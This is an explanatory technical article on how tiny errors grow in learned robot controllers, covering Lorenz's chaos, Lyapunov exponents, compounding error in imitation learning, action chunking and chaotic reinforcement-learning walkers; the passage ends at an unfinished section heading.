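# Butterfly effects in learned robot behaviour: how stored experience or expert knowledge can produce dangerous outcomes

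## What a butterfly effect in a robot is

A butterfly effect occurs when a very small difference in a system's state grows into a large difference in its later behaviour. The term comes from weather research, and people now also use it for machines that learn. A learning robot acts on stored experience and expert knowledge: movements that a person demonstrated, results of its own trial and error, notes on past tasks, and rules and limits that engineers wrote. Small flaws in this material are unavoidable. Most have no visible effect, but others grow until the robot falls, drops something hot or hits somebody. Whether a flaw fades or grows often depends more on the process it enters than on its size.

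### Lorenz's rounded numbers

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came across the butterfly effect around 1960 while running a simple weather model with twelve variables. In *The Essence of Chaos*, Lorenz (1993) recalled that he wanted a closer look at one stretch of simulated weather, so he stopped the computer, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted it. An hour later, the computer had simulated about two months of weather, and the results looked nothing like those of the first run. When he compared the printouts, he found that the two runs had diverged gradually. They began alike, then differed in the last decimal place, then in the one before it, and the difference doubled about every four days.

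The discrepancy came from the printout, which gave only three decimals while the machine calculated with more. Gleick's *Chaos* gives the numbers as .506127 in memory and .506 on paper, a difference of about one part in four thousand. A difference that doubles every four days grows roughly four-thousandfold in twelve doublings, or 48 days, which fits Lorenz's recollection that all resemblance disappeared somewhere in the second month.

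The model had no randomness, so exactly the same input would have produced the same weather again. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) concluded that two states differing by imperceptible amounts may evolve into considerably different ones. In a system with this property, called sensitive dependence on initial conditions, two almost identical states eventually lead to states no more alike than two picked at random from the system's history.

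Sensitive dependence is a stronger condition than "small causes, large effects". A system that magnifies differences by a fixed factor of a hundred turns a difference of one unit into a hundred units, but a difference of a hundredth of a unit into only one unit. Under sensitive dependence, the smaller difference also grows to a hundred units, but takes longer.

In the title of a 1972 talk, Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil sets off a tornado in Texas. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) traces the popular name "butterfly effect" to that talk. Lorenz left the question open, but he pointed out that if a flap could cause a tornado, it could equally well prevent one. Similarly, a small change in a robot's stored data may prevent a failure as easily as cause one.

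### Where a robot's behaviour comes from

The central part of a learned controller is the policy, the function that turns what a robot senses into its next action. Today it is usually a neural network. *Learning While Deploying* (2026), which describes a training method for fleets of robots, uses a typical one. This policy takes the robot's observation and an instruction such as "Make Tea" and produces a short sequence of actions, which the robot carries out before the policy chooses again. Engineers call such a network a vision-language-action model because it turns images and words into actions.

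In imitation learning, an expert demonstrates a task and a training program adjusts the robot's policy until its actions match those in the demonstrations. The simplest version is behaviour cloning. *LeRobot* (2026), which presents an open-source software library for robot learning, gives two reasons for the appeal of learning from demonstrations: nobody has to write down a formula for success, and the robot does less risky experimenting. The drawback is that demonstrations cover only the situations the expert got into. For example, a good driver's demonstrations rarely show what to do when two wheels are in a ditch.

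In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error. A designer writes a reward function that scores what happens, and training pushes the policy toward actions that collect as much reward as possible over a whole attempt, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. *Learning While Deploying* uses a reward of 1 when an attempt ends in success and 0 otherwise, so a robot that makes tea but spills some on the way gets the same reward as one that spills none. The method also stores past trials and keeps training the policy on samples from them. Each entry contains a situation, the actions that followed, the reward and the next situation.

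Robots can also store experience in a form that people can read. *Teach and Grow* (2026) describes a system in which a software agent learns the structure of new tasks through teaching and interaction, while a general policy carries out the individual steps. These explicit behaviours can later supply training data for a faster policy. A technician can find and delete a mistake in a readable record, but after a network has trained on that record, the mistake is no longer in a single line that can be deleted.

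Finally, engineers write some rules and thresholds by hand. A robot might stop when an obstacle comes within half a metre, treat a shape as a person when the classifier's confidence reaches 80 per cent, or give up after three failed grasps. These rules and the reward function are expert knowledge in the same sense as a demonstration. Each records somebody's judgement about situations the robot had not yet met.

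### The closed loop and its rate of growth

A robot at work runs in a closed loop. The policy picks an action, the action changes the robot's surroundings or posture, and the changed situation is what the policy receives next. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, write this as

s(t+1) = f(s(t), π(s(t)))

where s(t) is the state at step t, π is the policy and f stands for the physics. The state appears twice on the right-hand side, once directly and once through the policy, so an error in the state also alters the action that is supposed to correct it. Tests on recorded data lack this feature. There the next camera image comes from the recording, whatever the policy has just proposed.

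The standard measure of growth in such a loop is the Lyapunov exponent, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Start the system twice, from two states a tiny distance apart. Let both runs continue for a long time, divide the final distance by the initial one, take the natural logarithm of the ratio, and divide by the elapsed time. In symbols, with δ(0) for the distance at the start and δ(t) for the distance at time t,

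λ = (1/t) · ln( |δ(t)| / |δ(0)| )

in the limit where the starting distance shrinks towards zero and the time grows without end. Mathematicians shrink the distance first, so that the two runs stay close for as long as the measurement lasts. A positive λ means that neighbouring runs separate exponentially on average. A negative λ means that they close up. (A system with many variables has several exponents, one for each independent direction of disturbance; the largest normally decides the outcome.)

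In Lorenz's weather model, errors double every four days, which corresponds to an exponent λ of about 0.17 per day and a Lyapunov time, 1/λ, of nearly six days. How far ahead predictions remain useful also depends on the size of the initial error, so Rudd-Jones and colleagues give too strict a rule of thumb when they describe the Lyapunov time as the horizon beyond which predictions become effectively meaningless. Lorenz's two runs started so close together that they kept some resemblance for about eight Lyapunov times.

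### One millimetre, ten seconds

A toy calculation shows how little may separate a loop that calms down from one that runs away. Let x(t) be the distance, in millimetres, by which a robot's hand has strayed sideways from its intended path, and let u(t) be the correction that the controller applies:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t)

Without correction, the deviation x grows by a fifth at every step. At 50 steps a second, one millimetre would become a metre in less than a second. An expert prevents this with the correction u = −0.21x, which leaves 0.99x after each step. Suppose a policy learns from the expert's demonstrations, but its correction is slightly too weak, at u = −0.19x. This leaves 1.01x after each step, so the deviation still grows.

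For a deviation of 1 mm, the two corrections differ by 0.02 mm. After one second, the expert's deviation has shrunk to 0.6 mm and the copy's has grown to 1.6 mm, a difference an observer would hardly notice. After ten seconds, or 500 steps, the expert's deviation is about 0.007 mm and the copy's is about 145 mm. The exponents are ln 0.99 and ln 1.01, close to −0.01 and +0.01 per step, and the copy's deviation doubles every 1.4 seconds.

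A test on recorded data would give little warning. The expert's own deviations shrink as the recording goes on, so the copy faces ever smaller errors, and over the ten seconds its corrections differ from the expert's by only 0.004 mm on average. (Theorems on imitation learning establish when copying errors compound in this way in far more general systems.)

The damage in the example requires both the millimetre's disturbance and the small difference in strength between the expert's correction and the copy's. The disturbance would fade under the expert's control. A hand exactly on its path would stay there even under the copy's control, but no real hand is ever exactly on its path. Stored experience and expert knowledge usually affect the strength of the correction, which changes how a disturbance grows or dies out. The disturbance itself can come from anywhere, such as a worn gear, a draught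 or a rounded number.

### Three routes from small to large

The calculation illustrates *growth in the loop*, in which each step multiplies a deviation. The whole process happens within a single task, often within a few seconds. Researchers have measured positive exponents of this kind in simulated walking robots.

In *branching at a threshold*, a tiny difference changes the robot's behaviour immediately, without having to grow over time. If a robot must stop when an obstacle comes within 500 mm, it stops at a reading of 499 mm but not at 501 mm. The same 2 mm difference would change nothing between readings of 600 and 602 mm. The danger depends on where the limit lies and what the robot does on either side of it, so a Lyapunov exponent, which measures smooth growth from tiny differences, can miss it completely. The same thing happens when a classifier's score slips from just above a limit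 to just below it, which changes the label from "person" to "object" and makes the robot follow a different set of rules. Such labels have played a decisive part in accidents with self-driving cars.

A system can also have such a threshold without anyone having written it down. Motter and Campbell describe a strongly damped pendulum, driven at a regular rhythm, that settles into either clockwise or anticlockwise rotation. Both final motions are regular, but near the boundary between the starting states that lead to each, a minute difference at the start determines which one the pendulum settles into.

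Growth and branching often work together, as in Lorenz's favourite illustration, an old pinball machine. Two balls leave a pin in almost the same direction. The angle between their paths can grow tenfold each time they strike another pin, until one ball misses a pin that the other hits and they follow different routes from then on. To control the path for one more pin, a player must aim ten times as precisely.

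The slowest route is *feedback through storage*. Suppose a robot grips a cup slightly off centre without dropping it and saves the attempt as a success. The next time, it retrieves that record or trains on it, grips slightly further out, and saves that attempt too. No single run looks alarming, and the shift may take weeks. *The Butterfly Effect in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrara, 2023) describes the same pattern outside robotics. Software that predicts crime from past records sends police to the districts with the most reports, their presence leads to more reports and arrests there, and the new records confirm the old prediction.

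Only growth in the loop can be chaos in the strict sense. Lorenz required practically every state, not just some special ones, to drift apart from its neighbours, and his 1963 analysis also required the motion to stay within bounds. Even the copied controller above fails this test. Like a pencil standing on its point, it has a single unstable balance and moves away from it once disturbed, and Lorenz distinguished such cases from chaos. A threshold is not chaos because it separates only pairs of states on either side of it. Storage is not chaos either, because it changes the policy between runs, and under Lorenz's definition a system whose fixed quantities have changed is a different system.

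In popular use, "butterfly effect" covers all three routes and much else. Ferrara applies it to skewed samples, deliberate attacks on a model and feedback loops. One of his examples is a recruiting tool that learned to favour men because it was trained on ten years of mostly male applications. That stretches the term too far, because the skew ran through all the training data and a large cause had a large effect. The term is meaningful only when there is a comparison with a second run, or a second set of data, that was nearly the same and turned out very differently.

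### Divergence and danger

Two robots that end up doing different things may both be safe. One may clear the plates first and the other the glasses, or two walking robots may fall out of step while both keep walking. Rudd-Jones and colleagues point out that the paths of a chaotic system separate exponentially but can still remain inside a bounded region forever. If every state in that region is harmless, a positive Lyapunov exponent makes the robot hard to predict but no more dangerous.

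The reverse case is worse and easier to overlook. If a cleaning robot rolls towards the top of the stairs from every corner of the room, and then over the edge, its paths converge and its exponent on the way there is negative. The robot's behaviour is dangerous even though it is stable and repeatable.

A hazard is a state that can lead to harm, even if none occurs, such as a full cup at the edge of a table, a heavy arm moving fast near a face, or a car at speed with a pedestrian ahead. Whether a state is hazardous depends on both the robot and its surroundings. On an empty bench, the copied controller's 145 mm deviation is a nuisance. If a cup of boiling water stands 100 mm from the intended path, the hand reaches it after 9.3 seconds. If the task lasts only five seconds, the deviation reaches 12 mm and the hand doesn't touch the cup. A better sensor that halves the starting error delays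 contact by only 1.4 seconds, while restoring the correction from 0.19 to the expert's 0.21 prevents contact.

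## A robot that copies an expert almost perfectly

The copied controller that strayed by 145 mm applied corrections only slightly weaker than the expert's. Its deviation grew through what researchers call *compounding error*, in which small action errors take the robot into states where the next error is larger or more likely. An early bound on the damage, from 2010, suits choices between separate options, such as chess moves. It made the problem look manageable, but most robot movements are continuous.

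### One mistake can spoil the rest of the task

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell studied behaviour cloning for a task of T steps. Suppose that, in the situations the expert gets into, the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability e at each step, and that every bad step adds a penalty of 1. A wrong action can take the robot to a place the expert never visited, where no demonstration shows what to do, so every later step may be bad too. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give the general rule that the extra penalty is at most the expected number of mistakes times the largest penalty one mistake can cause. With Te expected mistakes and a penalty of up to T for each, the bound is T²e. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average penalty would be Te.

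With e = 0.001 and T = 100, mistakes that simply added up would produce an average of 0.1 bad steps per attempt, while the bound is 10. A robot that never recovers from its first mistake goes wrong in about 9.5% of attempts and averages 4.9 bad steps per attempt, nearly fifty times the simple sum. Doubling the task's length raises the bound fourfold, to 40.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the robot's own mistakes

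In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which fills the gap in the data. It works in rounds:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and a training program fits a policy to the demonstrations.
2. The robot attempts the task under this policy and records the situations it gets into, including those that its own mistakes lead to.
3. The expert goes through these situations and gives the right action for each.
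4. The training program adds the answers to the earlier data and trains the policy again. The robot then makes new attempts, as in step 2.

After a few rounds, the data include examples of what to do with two wheels in the ditch. The method requires the expert to stay available and the robot to make mistakes, which is acceptable in a simulator but less so with a real car or a pan of hot oil. In a variant called HG-DAgger (for "human-gated"), a person watches and takes over when the robot goes wrong. The corrections become new training data, but the robot stays in control until the person notices the mistake.

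### When every action is slightly wrong

The bound T²e treats an action as either right or wrong. If the expert moves a hand by 10 mm and the copy moves it by 10.001 mm, that counts as a mistake, and a copied movement practically never matches exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for the simple case of a program that learns a gently varying curve from n exact samples. Its typical error can shrink in proportion to 1/n, but the probability that it misses the exact value remains 1. With e = 1 and T = 100, the bound is 10,000 bad steps, which is more than the 100 steps in the task.

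They therefore asked how far small errors can grow in conditions that seem to favour the robot. States x and actions u are lists of real numbers, and f again stands for the physics that turns them into the next state. The expert's action depends only on the current state. A learning method receives n noise-free demonstrations of H steps each. It has no access to f, cannot try out actions and cannot ask the expert further questions. Both f and the expert's policy are smooth, with no jumps or sharp corners.

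The system must also be exponentially stable. Let it run twice, from different starting states x(1) and x′(1) and with different actions u and u′. Exponential stability means that there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 for which the two runs always satisfy

‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ C ρ^t ‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + Σ C ρ^(t−k) ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖

where the sum runs over all steps k from 1 to t. The first term says that the effect of a different start fades, and the sum says the same of every difference in action. With ρ = 0.9, about a third of the effect remains after ten steps, apart from the constant C. The theorem requires this property twice, once for the system without a controller and once for the system under the expert's control. A stray nudge therefore dies away whether the expert is acting or nobody is.

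Even here, a near-perfect copy can run away. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of such problems in which it is possible to match the expert on the demonstrated states with a small error ε, which shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. But whatever method produces a smooth, deterministic policy, the family contains a problem on which the error in operation is at least of the order of

min( 1.05^H · ε, a ceiling )

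The ceiling depends on how steep and how sharply curved the policy is allowed to be. Until the error reaches that ceiling, it grows about 130-fold over 100 steps and 17,000-fold over 200, a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.05 per step. The probability of such a large error stays above a fixed level however long the task is, so rare bad luck does not explain the result. Adding the same random noise to the policy's actions in every state doesn't help. Neither does using the demonstrations more cleverly, for example through reinforcement learning on recorded data.

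This is a worst case. The theorem proves that such problems exist, without saying how often a real robot meets one.

### Two systems with identical demonstrations

The proof rests on a pair of systems whose demonstrations are the same but which need opposite corrections. Each has a state with two coordinates, p and q. With the numbers from the team's simulation, the coordinate p changes as follows:

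- System A: p(t+1) = 1.125 p + 0.1875 q + u
- System B: p(t+1) = −0.969 p + 0.1875 q + u

Without a controller, both systems settle to zero. In system A, the factor 1.125 alone would drive p away from zero, but p also affects q, which then pulls p back. In system B, p changes sign at every step and its magnitude slowly shrinks.

Each system has its own expert, and both experts bring p to zero in one step. The expert in system A pushes against p, with u = −1.125 p − 0.1875 q. The expert in system B pushes in the same direction as p, with u = 0.969 p − 0.1875 q, because the system is about to flip the sign of p. In the demonstrations that show how the experts respond near zero, p is always zero, so both formulas reduce to u = −0.1875 q and the records are identical.

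A good copy learns the term −0.1875 q, which cancels the influence of q on p. In system A, only that influence kept p from growing. p then depends only on itself and on the copy's own response to it, a term a·p that the demonstrations contain no information about. Each step multiplies p by 1.125 + a in system A and by −0.969 + a in system B. For p to shrink, a must lie between −2.125 and −0.125 in system A, and between −0.031 and 1.969 in system B. These ranges do not overlap. The best compromise, a ≈ −0.08, multiplies the size of p by about 1.047 per step in either system, or nearly a hundredfold in 100 steps.

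The initial deviation comes from ordinary learning error. Half of the runs start in a different region, where the expert's first action exactly cancels a complicated curve. The copy has learned this curve only approximately, so p is small but not zero after the first step. A policy could avoid the growth by doing nothing, since both systems settle by themselves. But it would then no longer copy the expert, who acts whenever q is not zero.

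### No input at all beats the trained policies

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated the construction. They trained policies on 8,192 demonstrations in a four-dimensional version of system A and ran each policy for up to 32 steps from 80 starting states. They measured the largest drift in the direction of p, where the expert's drift is zero.

With plain behaviour cloning, the drift grew steeply with the length of the run. It also grew during training, even as the error on held-out demonstrations fell, so an engineer who judged progress by recorded data would have kept training while the policy got worse. Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by starting with random numbers and removing noise in stages, drifted less. It drifted even less when it carried out four or eight actions at a time.

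Random inputs, and no input at all, eventually produced smaller errors than every learned policy. Their errors were larger at first, but the system's own stability kept them from accumulating. Low drift is not enough to complete a task, since an arm that receives no commands does no work. But the comparison shows that the instability arose in the loop between the system and the imperfect copy, because the system alone was stable.

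### The exits

The exponential bound for stable systems applies to policies that are smooth, depend only on the current state, and have either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. The construction fails if any one of these restrictions is dropped. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-variable system, x(t+1) = ±ρ x(t) + u(t), where ρ is a known number above 1 but the sign is unknown.

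A policy with access to earlier states and actions can infer the sign from the result of its first action and then cancel the deviation. A policy without that history can still succeed if it is not smooth. Its response switches between ρx and −ρx in bands that narrow toward zero. A deviation then grows by only a limited factor before it lands in a band with the right response, which cancels it.

The random solution is more troubling for a machine near people. At each step the policy chooses ρx or −ρx with equal probability, which either removes the deviation or multiplies it by 2ρ. With ρ = 1.05, the deviation after ten steps is zero in all but one of 1,024 runs on average. In the remaining run it is 1,668 times its original size. With a broader class of smooth random policies, either the error still grows exponentially or extra data reduces it more slowly than it reduces the error on the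 demonstrations.

Other ways to avoid the theorem's result keep the same kind of policy but change the information available to the learning method. If the true equations of the system are known, the learning method can be restricted to policies that keep the system stable. The theorem also does not cover methods that interact further with the expert or the surroundings. And if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out, with a smooth probability density around the usual path, plain behaviour cloning is enough, because the bound on the error in operation grows only in proportion to the length of the task. This last result requires the system to be stable under the expert's control, but not without that control.

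When the system itself is unstable, like a balancing robot or the hand in the one-millimetre example, the factor in the lower bound rises from 1.05^H to 2^H, which is about a million after 20 steps, again up to a ceiling. The bound now holds for every policy, including non-smooth, random and history-dependent ones. The one-variable tricks are consistent with this because the theorem needs a number of variables that grows slowly with the length of the task. In the worst case, therefore, expert demonstrations alone are not enough, whatever the network or training method.

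### Carrying out actions in chunks

In action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot carries out several of them before the policy receives new sensor readings. Control engineers usually distrust this because a robot that ignores its sensors cannot correct itself. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why it can still help in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. If the system is stable by itself and the policy's feedback makes it unstable, less frequent feedback gives old deviations time to fade.

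Suppose, as a simplified example, that each new decision by the policy can triple a deviation, while the system's own damping removes 10% per step. With ten-step chunks, the deviation is multiplied by 3 × 0.9^10 = 1.05 from one chunk to the next, so it grows. With eleven-step chunks, the factor is 0.94 and it shrinks. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks keep the total squared error in operation within a constant multiple of the squared error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system. The theorem assumes that the predicted actions would be stable in some model of the system, even if that model is wrong.

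Many robot arms roughly meet the main condition. Their policy sets a target position for the hand, and a fast low-level controller pulls the hand towards it, so the effect of a slightly wrong target fades. Experiments on Tool Hang, a difficult simulated task for such an arm, used a deterministic expert and gave the policies the full state. Carrying out somewhat longer chunks raised success drastically, whereas predicting longer sequences without carrying them out made little lasting difference. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a low-level controller, chunking led to very poor performance. Chunking would also do harm in the one-millimetre example, because a disturbance at the start of an eight-step chunk would more than quadruple before the next correction.

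*Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (Park and Lee, 2026) shows how large the gap can be in practice. Park and Lee tested a simulated seven-joint arm on 51 manipulation tasks, with 100 demonstrations and 50 test runs per task. Six methods that predict one action at a time succeeded in 0.5 to 9.8% of runs. Of these, plain behaviour cloning did worst and a method that explicitly trains for stability did best. Six methods that predict 20 actions and carry out all of them succeeded in 47.6 to 58.8% of runs.

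The two groups also differ in network design and training objective, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to chunking. The demonstrations came from a program that planned the movements in advance, and a policy that receives only the current state has no access to that plan. Some of the advantage of longer sequences may therefore come from following a plan through rather than from damping.

### Demonstrations with deliberate disturbances

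For systems that are not stable on their own, Zhang and colleagues change the data instead. While the expert controls the robot, a program adds small random disturbances to the expert's actions. The robot carries out the disturbed action, but the record contains the action the expert intended. The data then include the expert's recoveries from small deviations, especially in the directions where wrong actions push the system most strongly.

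In the one-millimetre example, the expert's deviations shrink during a demonstration, and so does the evidence of how strongly the expert corrects them. Steady disturbances would continue to provide that evidence. The team proves that, with a mixture of disturbed and undisturbed demonstrations, the bound on the error grows in proportion to task length instead of exponentially. This requires the expert's control to be stable and the system and policies to be smooth. Undisturbed demonstrations are necessary because the disturbances also shift the average path, so a policy trained only on disturbed demonstrations learns the wrong path.

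On simulated running robots, this single round of data collection performed about as well as DAgger, without letting the learned policy make its own mistakes. Recording the intended actions was important. With disturbances of about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, policies that learned from the disturbed actions failed catastrophically, while those that learned from the intended ones improved. The method is limited outside a simulator because someone has to let a machine jerk about at random during a demonstration. Zhang and colleagues warn that it may be undesirable for highly dexterous work.

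Park and Lee avoid the jerking by altering existing recordings. Their program shifts the robot's recorded joint positions slightly and trains only the last ten of the 20 predicted actions to match the demonstration, so the first ten can steer the robot back to the demonstrated path. This raised average success for all six sequence methods, to between 56.0 and 68.2%, though these figures slightly overstate the method's success because they use the best setting for each task. When similar shifts were used but all 20 actions were trained to match the demonstration, average success was only 46.2 to 60.0%, perhaps because the demonstrated actions include no movement back to the path.

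### What the expert remembers

A different explanation for the success of chunking is that it compensates for a policy's lack of memory. A person demonstrating a task remembers what has just happened, while many policies receive only the latest one or two camera frames. Suppose the expert always pauses for ten frames before inserting a part. In the recordings, the third frame of the pause looks just like the ninth, but the expert keeps waiting after the third and soon moves after the ninth. A policy that decides anew at every frame may wait far too long or forever. If it carries out a long chunk of actions, it has a good chance of getting through the pause.

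Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested this by changing the expert and keeping almost everything else fixed. They trained diffusion policies on four simulated tasks: attaching a table leg, pushing a T-shaped block, inserting a gear and doing kitchen chores. Each policy received two frames and predicted 15 actions, and the robot carried out between 1 and 15 of them before the next decision. The datasets contained at least 200 demonstrations, and each reported success rate is based on 500 runs.

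With human demonstrations, success on all four tasks was highest at an intermediate number of actions per chunk. With experts that acted only on information the policy also received, success was highest at one action per chunk and fell almost steadily as chunks got longer. For the table-leg task, the team then gave the scripted expert a memory, so that it followed a hidden plan, waited up to 16 steps before moving on and sometimes repeated its alignment movements. Success was again highest with chunks of intermediate length.

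The failures fit this explanation. Robots with short chunks repeatedly lined up with the table leg without gripping it. In the kitchen, one headed for the light switch, then abruptly turned towards a knob and collided. Repeated lining up mostly wastes time, but an abrupt turn can hurt somebody. Reaching for the light switch and reaching for the knob had each been correct in some demonstration, so the danger came from changing from one to the other halfway.

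On the table-leg task, the team also tried to reduce compounding error directly. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the memoryless expert did best with chunks of four actions. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, extra data shifted the advantage only slightly towards shorter chunks. Three rounds of HG-DAgger, each with 40 corrections, shifted it slightly for the policy copying the memoryless expert and not noticeably for the one copying the expert with a memory. The corrections fixed missed insertions but not the endless alignment, because they came from an expert with the same hidden memory. Random disturbances during demonstrations gave no clear shift, though the team does not consider this a clean test.

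These findings seem to conflict with the Tool Hang experiment, where chunking helped even though the expert had no hidden memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, Zhang and colleagues trained on 100 demonstrations or fewer, and having so little data makes compounding error worse. Second, their expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, so keeping only its successful runs may have made the recorded behaviour depend on more than the current state.

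The first reason is convincing, because the table-leg policies also performed better with chunks when they were trained on only 100 demonstrations. The second is weaker, because a deterministic expert that acts on the full state takes the same action in a given state whether or not the run later succeeds. Removing the failed runs therefore changes which states appear in the data, but not what the expert does in them.

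Most of the conflict therefore reflects differences in conditions. Chunking suppresses compounding error when data are scarce and the machine is stable by itself, and it compensates for gaps in memory when people give the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues never ruled out a role for memory, and Lazzati and colleagues (2026), whose analysis Zeng and colleagues cite, credit both effects. How much each effect contributes in other settings remains an open question. Zeng's team used only diffusion policies, which had drifted less than plain behaviour cloning in the simulation of system A, so the tests may understate compounding error in simpler policies.

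The difference matters for safety because a robot partway through a chunk does not react to anything new unless a separate monitor stops it. Current systems run chunks lasting up to half a second or a second. If missing memory is the main problem, a longer record of past frames should make such long chunks unnecessary. On the table leg, with 1,000 demonstrations from the scripted expert with a memory, policies that received 12 to 20 frames reached 93.2% success with fewer than four actions per decision. The best two-frame policy needed six actions per decision to reach 90.6%.

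Zeng and colleagues then repeated the comparison on a real two-armed robot. In one task it had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle, and in the other it had to slide a slip of paper into a small bag without creasing it. The table shows the success rates over 20 trials.

| Frames the policy receives | Pill: 2 actions | Pill: 4 actions | Pill: 8 actions | Slip: 2 actions | Slip: 4 actions | Slip: 8 actions |
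|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 65% | 65% |

With only twenty trials, the margins are wide: the 95% interval for the pill task is 70 to 97% for the best eight-frame policy and 53 to 89% for the best two-frame policy. In both tasks, however, the best number of actions per decision fell from eight with two frames to two with eight frames.

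At ten actions a second, that cuts the time between decisions from 0.8 to 0.2 seconds. A hand moving at half a metre per second would travel 10 cm between decisions instead of 40. But a longer record also makes a new situation more likely to differ from everything in the demonstrations, and with twelve frames the best result fell to 75% in both tasks.

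## A simulated walker disturbed by a fraction of a degree

Policies trained without an expert can also multiply small deviations. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in simulated bodies trained by trial and error. One, Walker, is a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. They repeatedly started a trained Walker in the same posture, except for a torso tilt of 0.0005 degrees one way or the other. On a torso half a metre long, that shifts the top by about four thousandths of a millimetre.

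After about 50 steps, the runs had clearly separated, and their total rewards differed considerably. (A step here is one decision by the policy and is much shorter than a footstep.) The simulator and the policy were both deterministic, so only the tilt could have caused the difference. A deviation must grow 12,000-fold to go from 0.0005 degrees to six degrees. Over 50 steps, that corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.19 per step, which means the deviation doubles in less than four steps.

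### Measuring a policy's exponents

Simply letting two walkers run on gives a poor estimate of the exponent. Once they are completely out of step, the distance between them stops growing, because their legs can only be so far apart. Young and Pugeault therefore used a procedure that Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues published in 1980:

1. Take a starting state and make one altered copy for each variable in it, at a distance of 0.0001. Walker has 18 variables, which are positions, angles and their rates of change.
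2. Run the original and the copies for ten steps under the same policy, and record how much each difference has grown or shrunk.
3. Scale the differences back to their original size and make them perpendicular to one another again. Otherwise they would all soon point in the direction of fastest growth.
4. Do this 100 times, for 1,000 steps in total, and average the logarithms of the growth factors.

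For Walker, this gives 18 exponents. Young and Pugeault call a system chaotic when its largest exponent is positive but the sum of its exponents is negative, so a small set of starting states shrinks in volume while stretching in some directions. These conditions do not guarantee that the motion stays bounded, but the floor and the joints limit the postures a simulated body can take.

Young and Pugeault tested three learning algorithms. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3 train a policy on stored records of past trials. Dreamer V3 also learns a model of how the body and its surroundings behave, and trains the policy on runs predicted by that model. The seven tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated bodies: moving a point to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up and then balancing it, making Walker stand, walk and run, and making a two-legged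 "cheetah" run. They trained each algorithm three times on each task, with different random seeds, and estimated the exponents from 20 starting states per policy.

### Steady carts and chaotic walkers

On the point and cart tasks, SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents, so a disturbed run rejoined the undisturbed one. These tasks reward a policy for holding the system in one place, which encourages the policy to correct any deviation. Dreamer V3 also scored well on them, but its exponents were small and positive. Its cart and pole kept moving within a small region instead of settling. On the four Walker and Cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced chaos.

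Young and Pugeault also ran every body without any commands. The largest exponent was then zero on every task, from which they conclude that the learned policies directly influence stability. The conclusion is correct, but this baseline is of little use for judging how stable walking could be, because a walker without commands collapses and lies on the floor. If it starts a millimetre further to the left, it ends up a millimetre further to the left, and a difference that neither grows nor shrinks has an exponent of zero.

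An upright body is unstable, which is partly why it is useful. In *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained simulated bodies with a reward for instability. The reward measures how fast small deviations would grow if the policy stopped responding to them, though the policy keeps responding. With no other reward, hanging pendulums and a flat humanoid figure swung themselves up and balanced. With an added reward for forward speed, Walker ran upright at 4.5 metres per second, with its torso at a height of 1.19 metres. With a reward for speed alone, Walker moved almost as fast but scooted along the ground with its torso at 0.46 metres.

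A body that is very sensitive under fixed commands can therefore still be steady under a policy that corrects it. However, rewarding sensitivity can produce bodies that earn reward by spinning or thrashing about, as some did until Shah and colleagues added damping to the joints.

### Neighbouring starts, different scores

Young and Pugeault also calculated an exponent for the reward that a policy receives at each step. It was negative on the point and cart tasks for all three algorithms, and positive on the Walker and Cheetah tasks. They then disturbed the start of a SAC policy's walk in one fixed direction by varying amounts, and plotted the total reward against the size of the disturbance. The curve is jagged, and disturbances of nearly the same size can give very different totals.

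A short calculation shows why looking at ever smaller disturbances does not smooth out such a curve. Measure distance so that 1 means complete separation, and start two runs a distance δ apart. With an exponent λ, they stay close for about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. If each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, all rewards after the separation carry a weight of at most

γ^( ln(1/δ)/λ ) = δ^α, with α = −ln γ / λ

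With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.16, α is about 0.06, so starting the runs a million times closer together lowers the limit on the difference in total reward by less than 60%. If λ is below −ln γ, which is about 0.01 here, the limit shrinks at least in proportion to δ and the curve is smooth. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) derives this threshold for small changes to a policy's weights, and the same reasoning applies to small changes in the starting state.

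Because of this jaggedness, a good run from one starting state in a safety test is weak evidence about nearby states. Averaging over many runs does not solve the problem. Young and Pugeault report interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, but nearly a quarter of the runs could end in a fall with little effect on the score. Even if none of their 80 evaluation runs of a policy had ended in a fall, the true rate of falls could be as high as 3.7%, at the 95% confidence level.

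### A penalty for divergence

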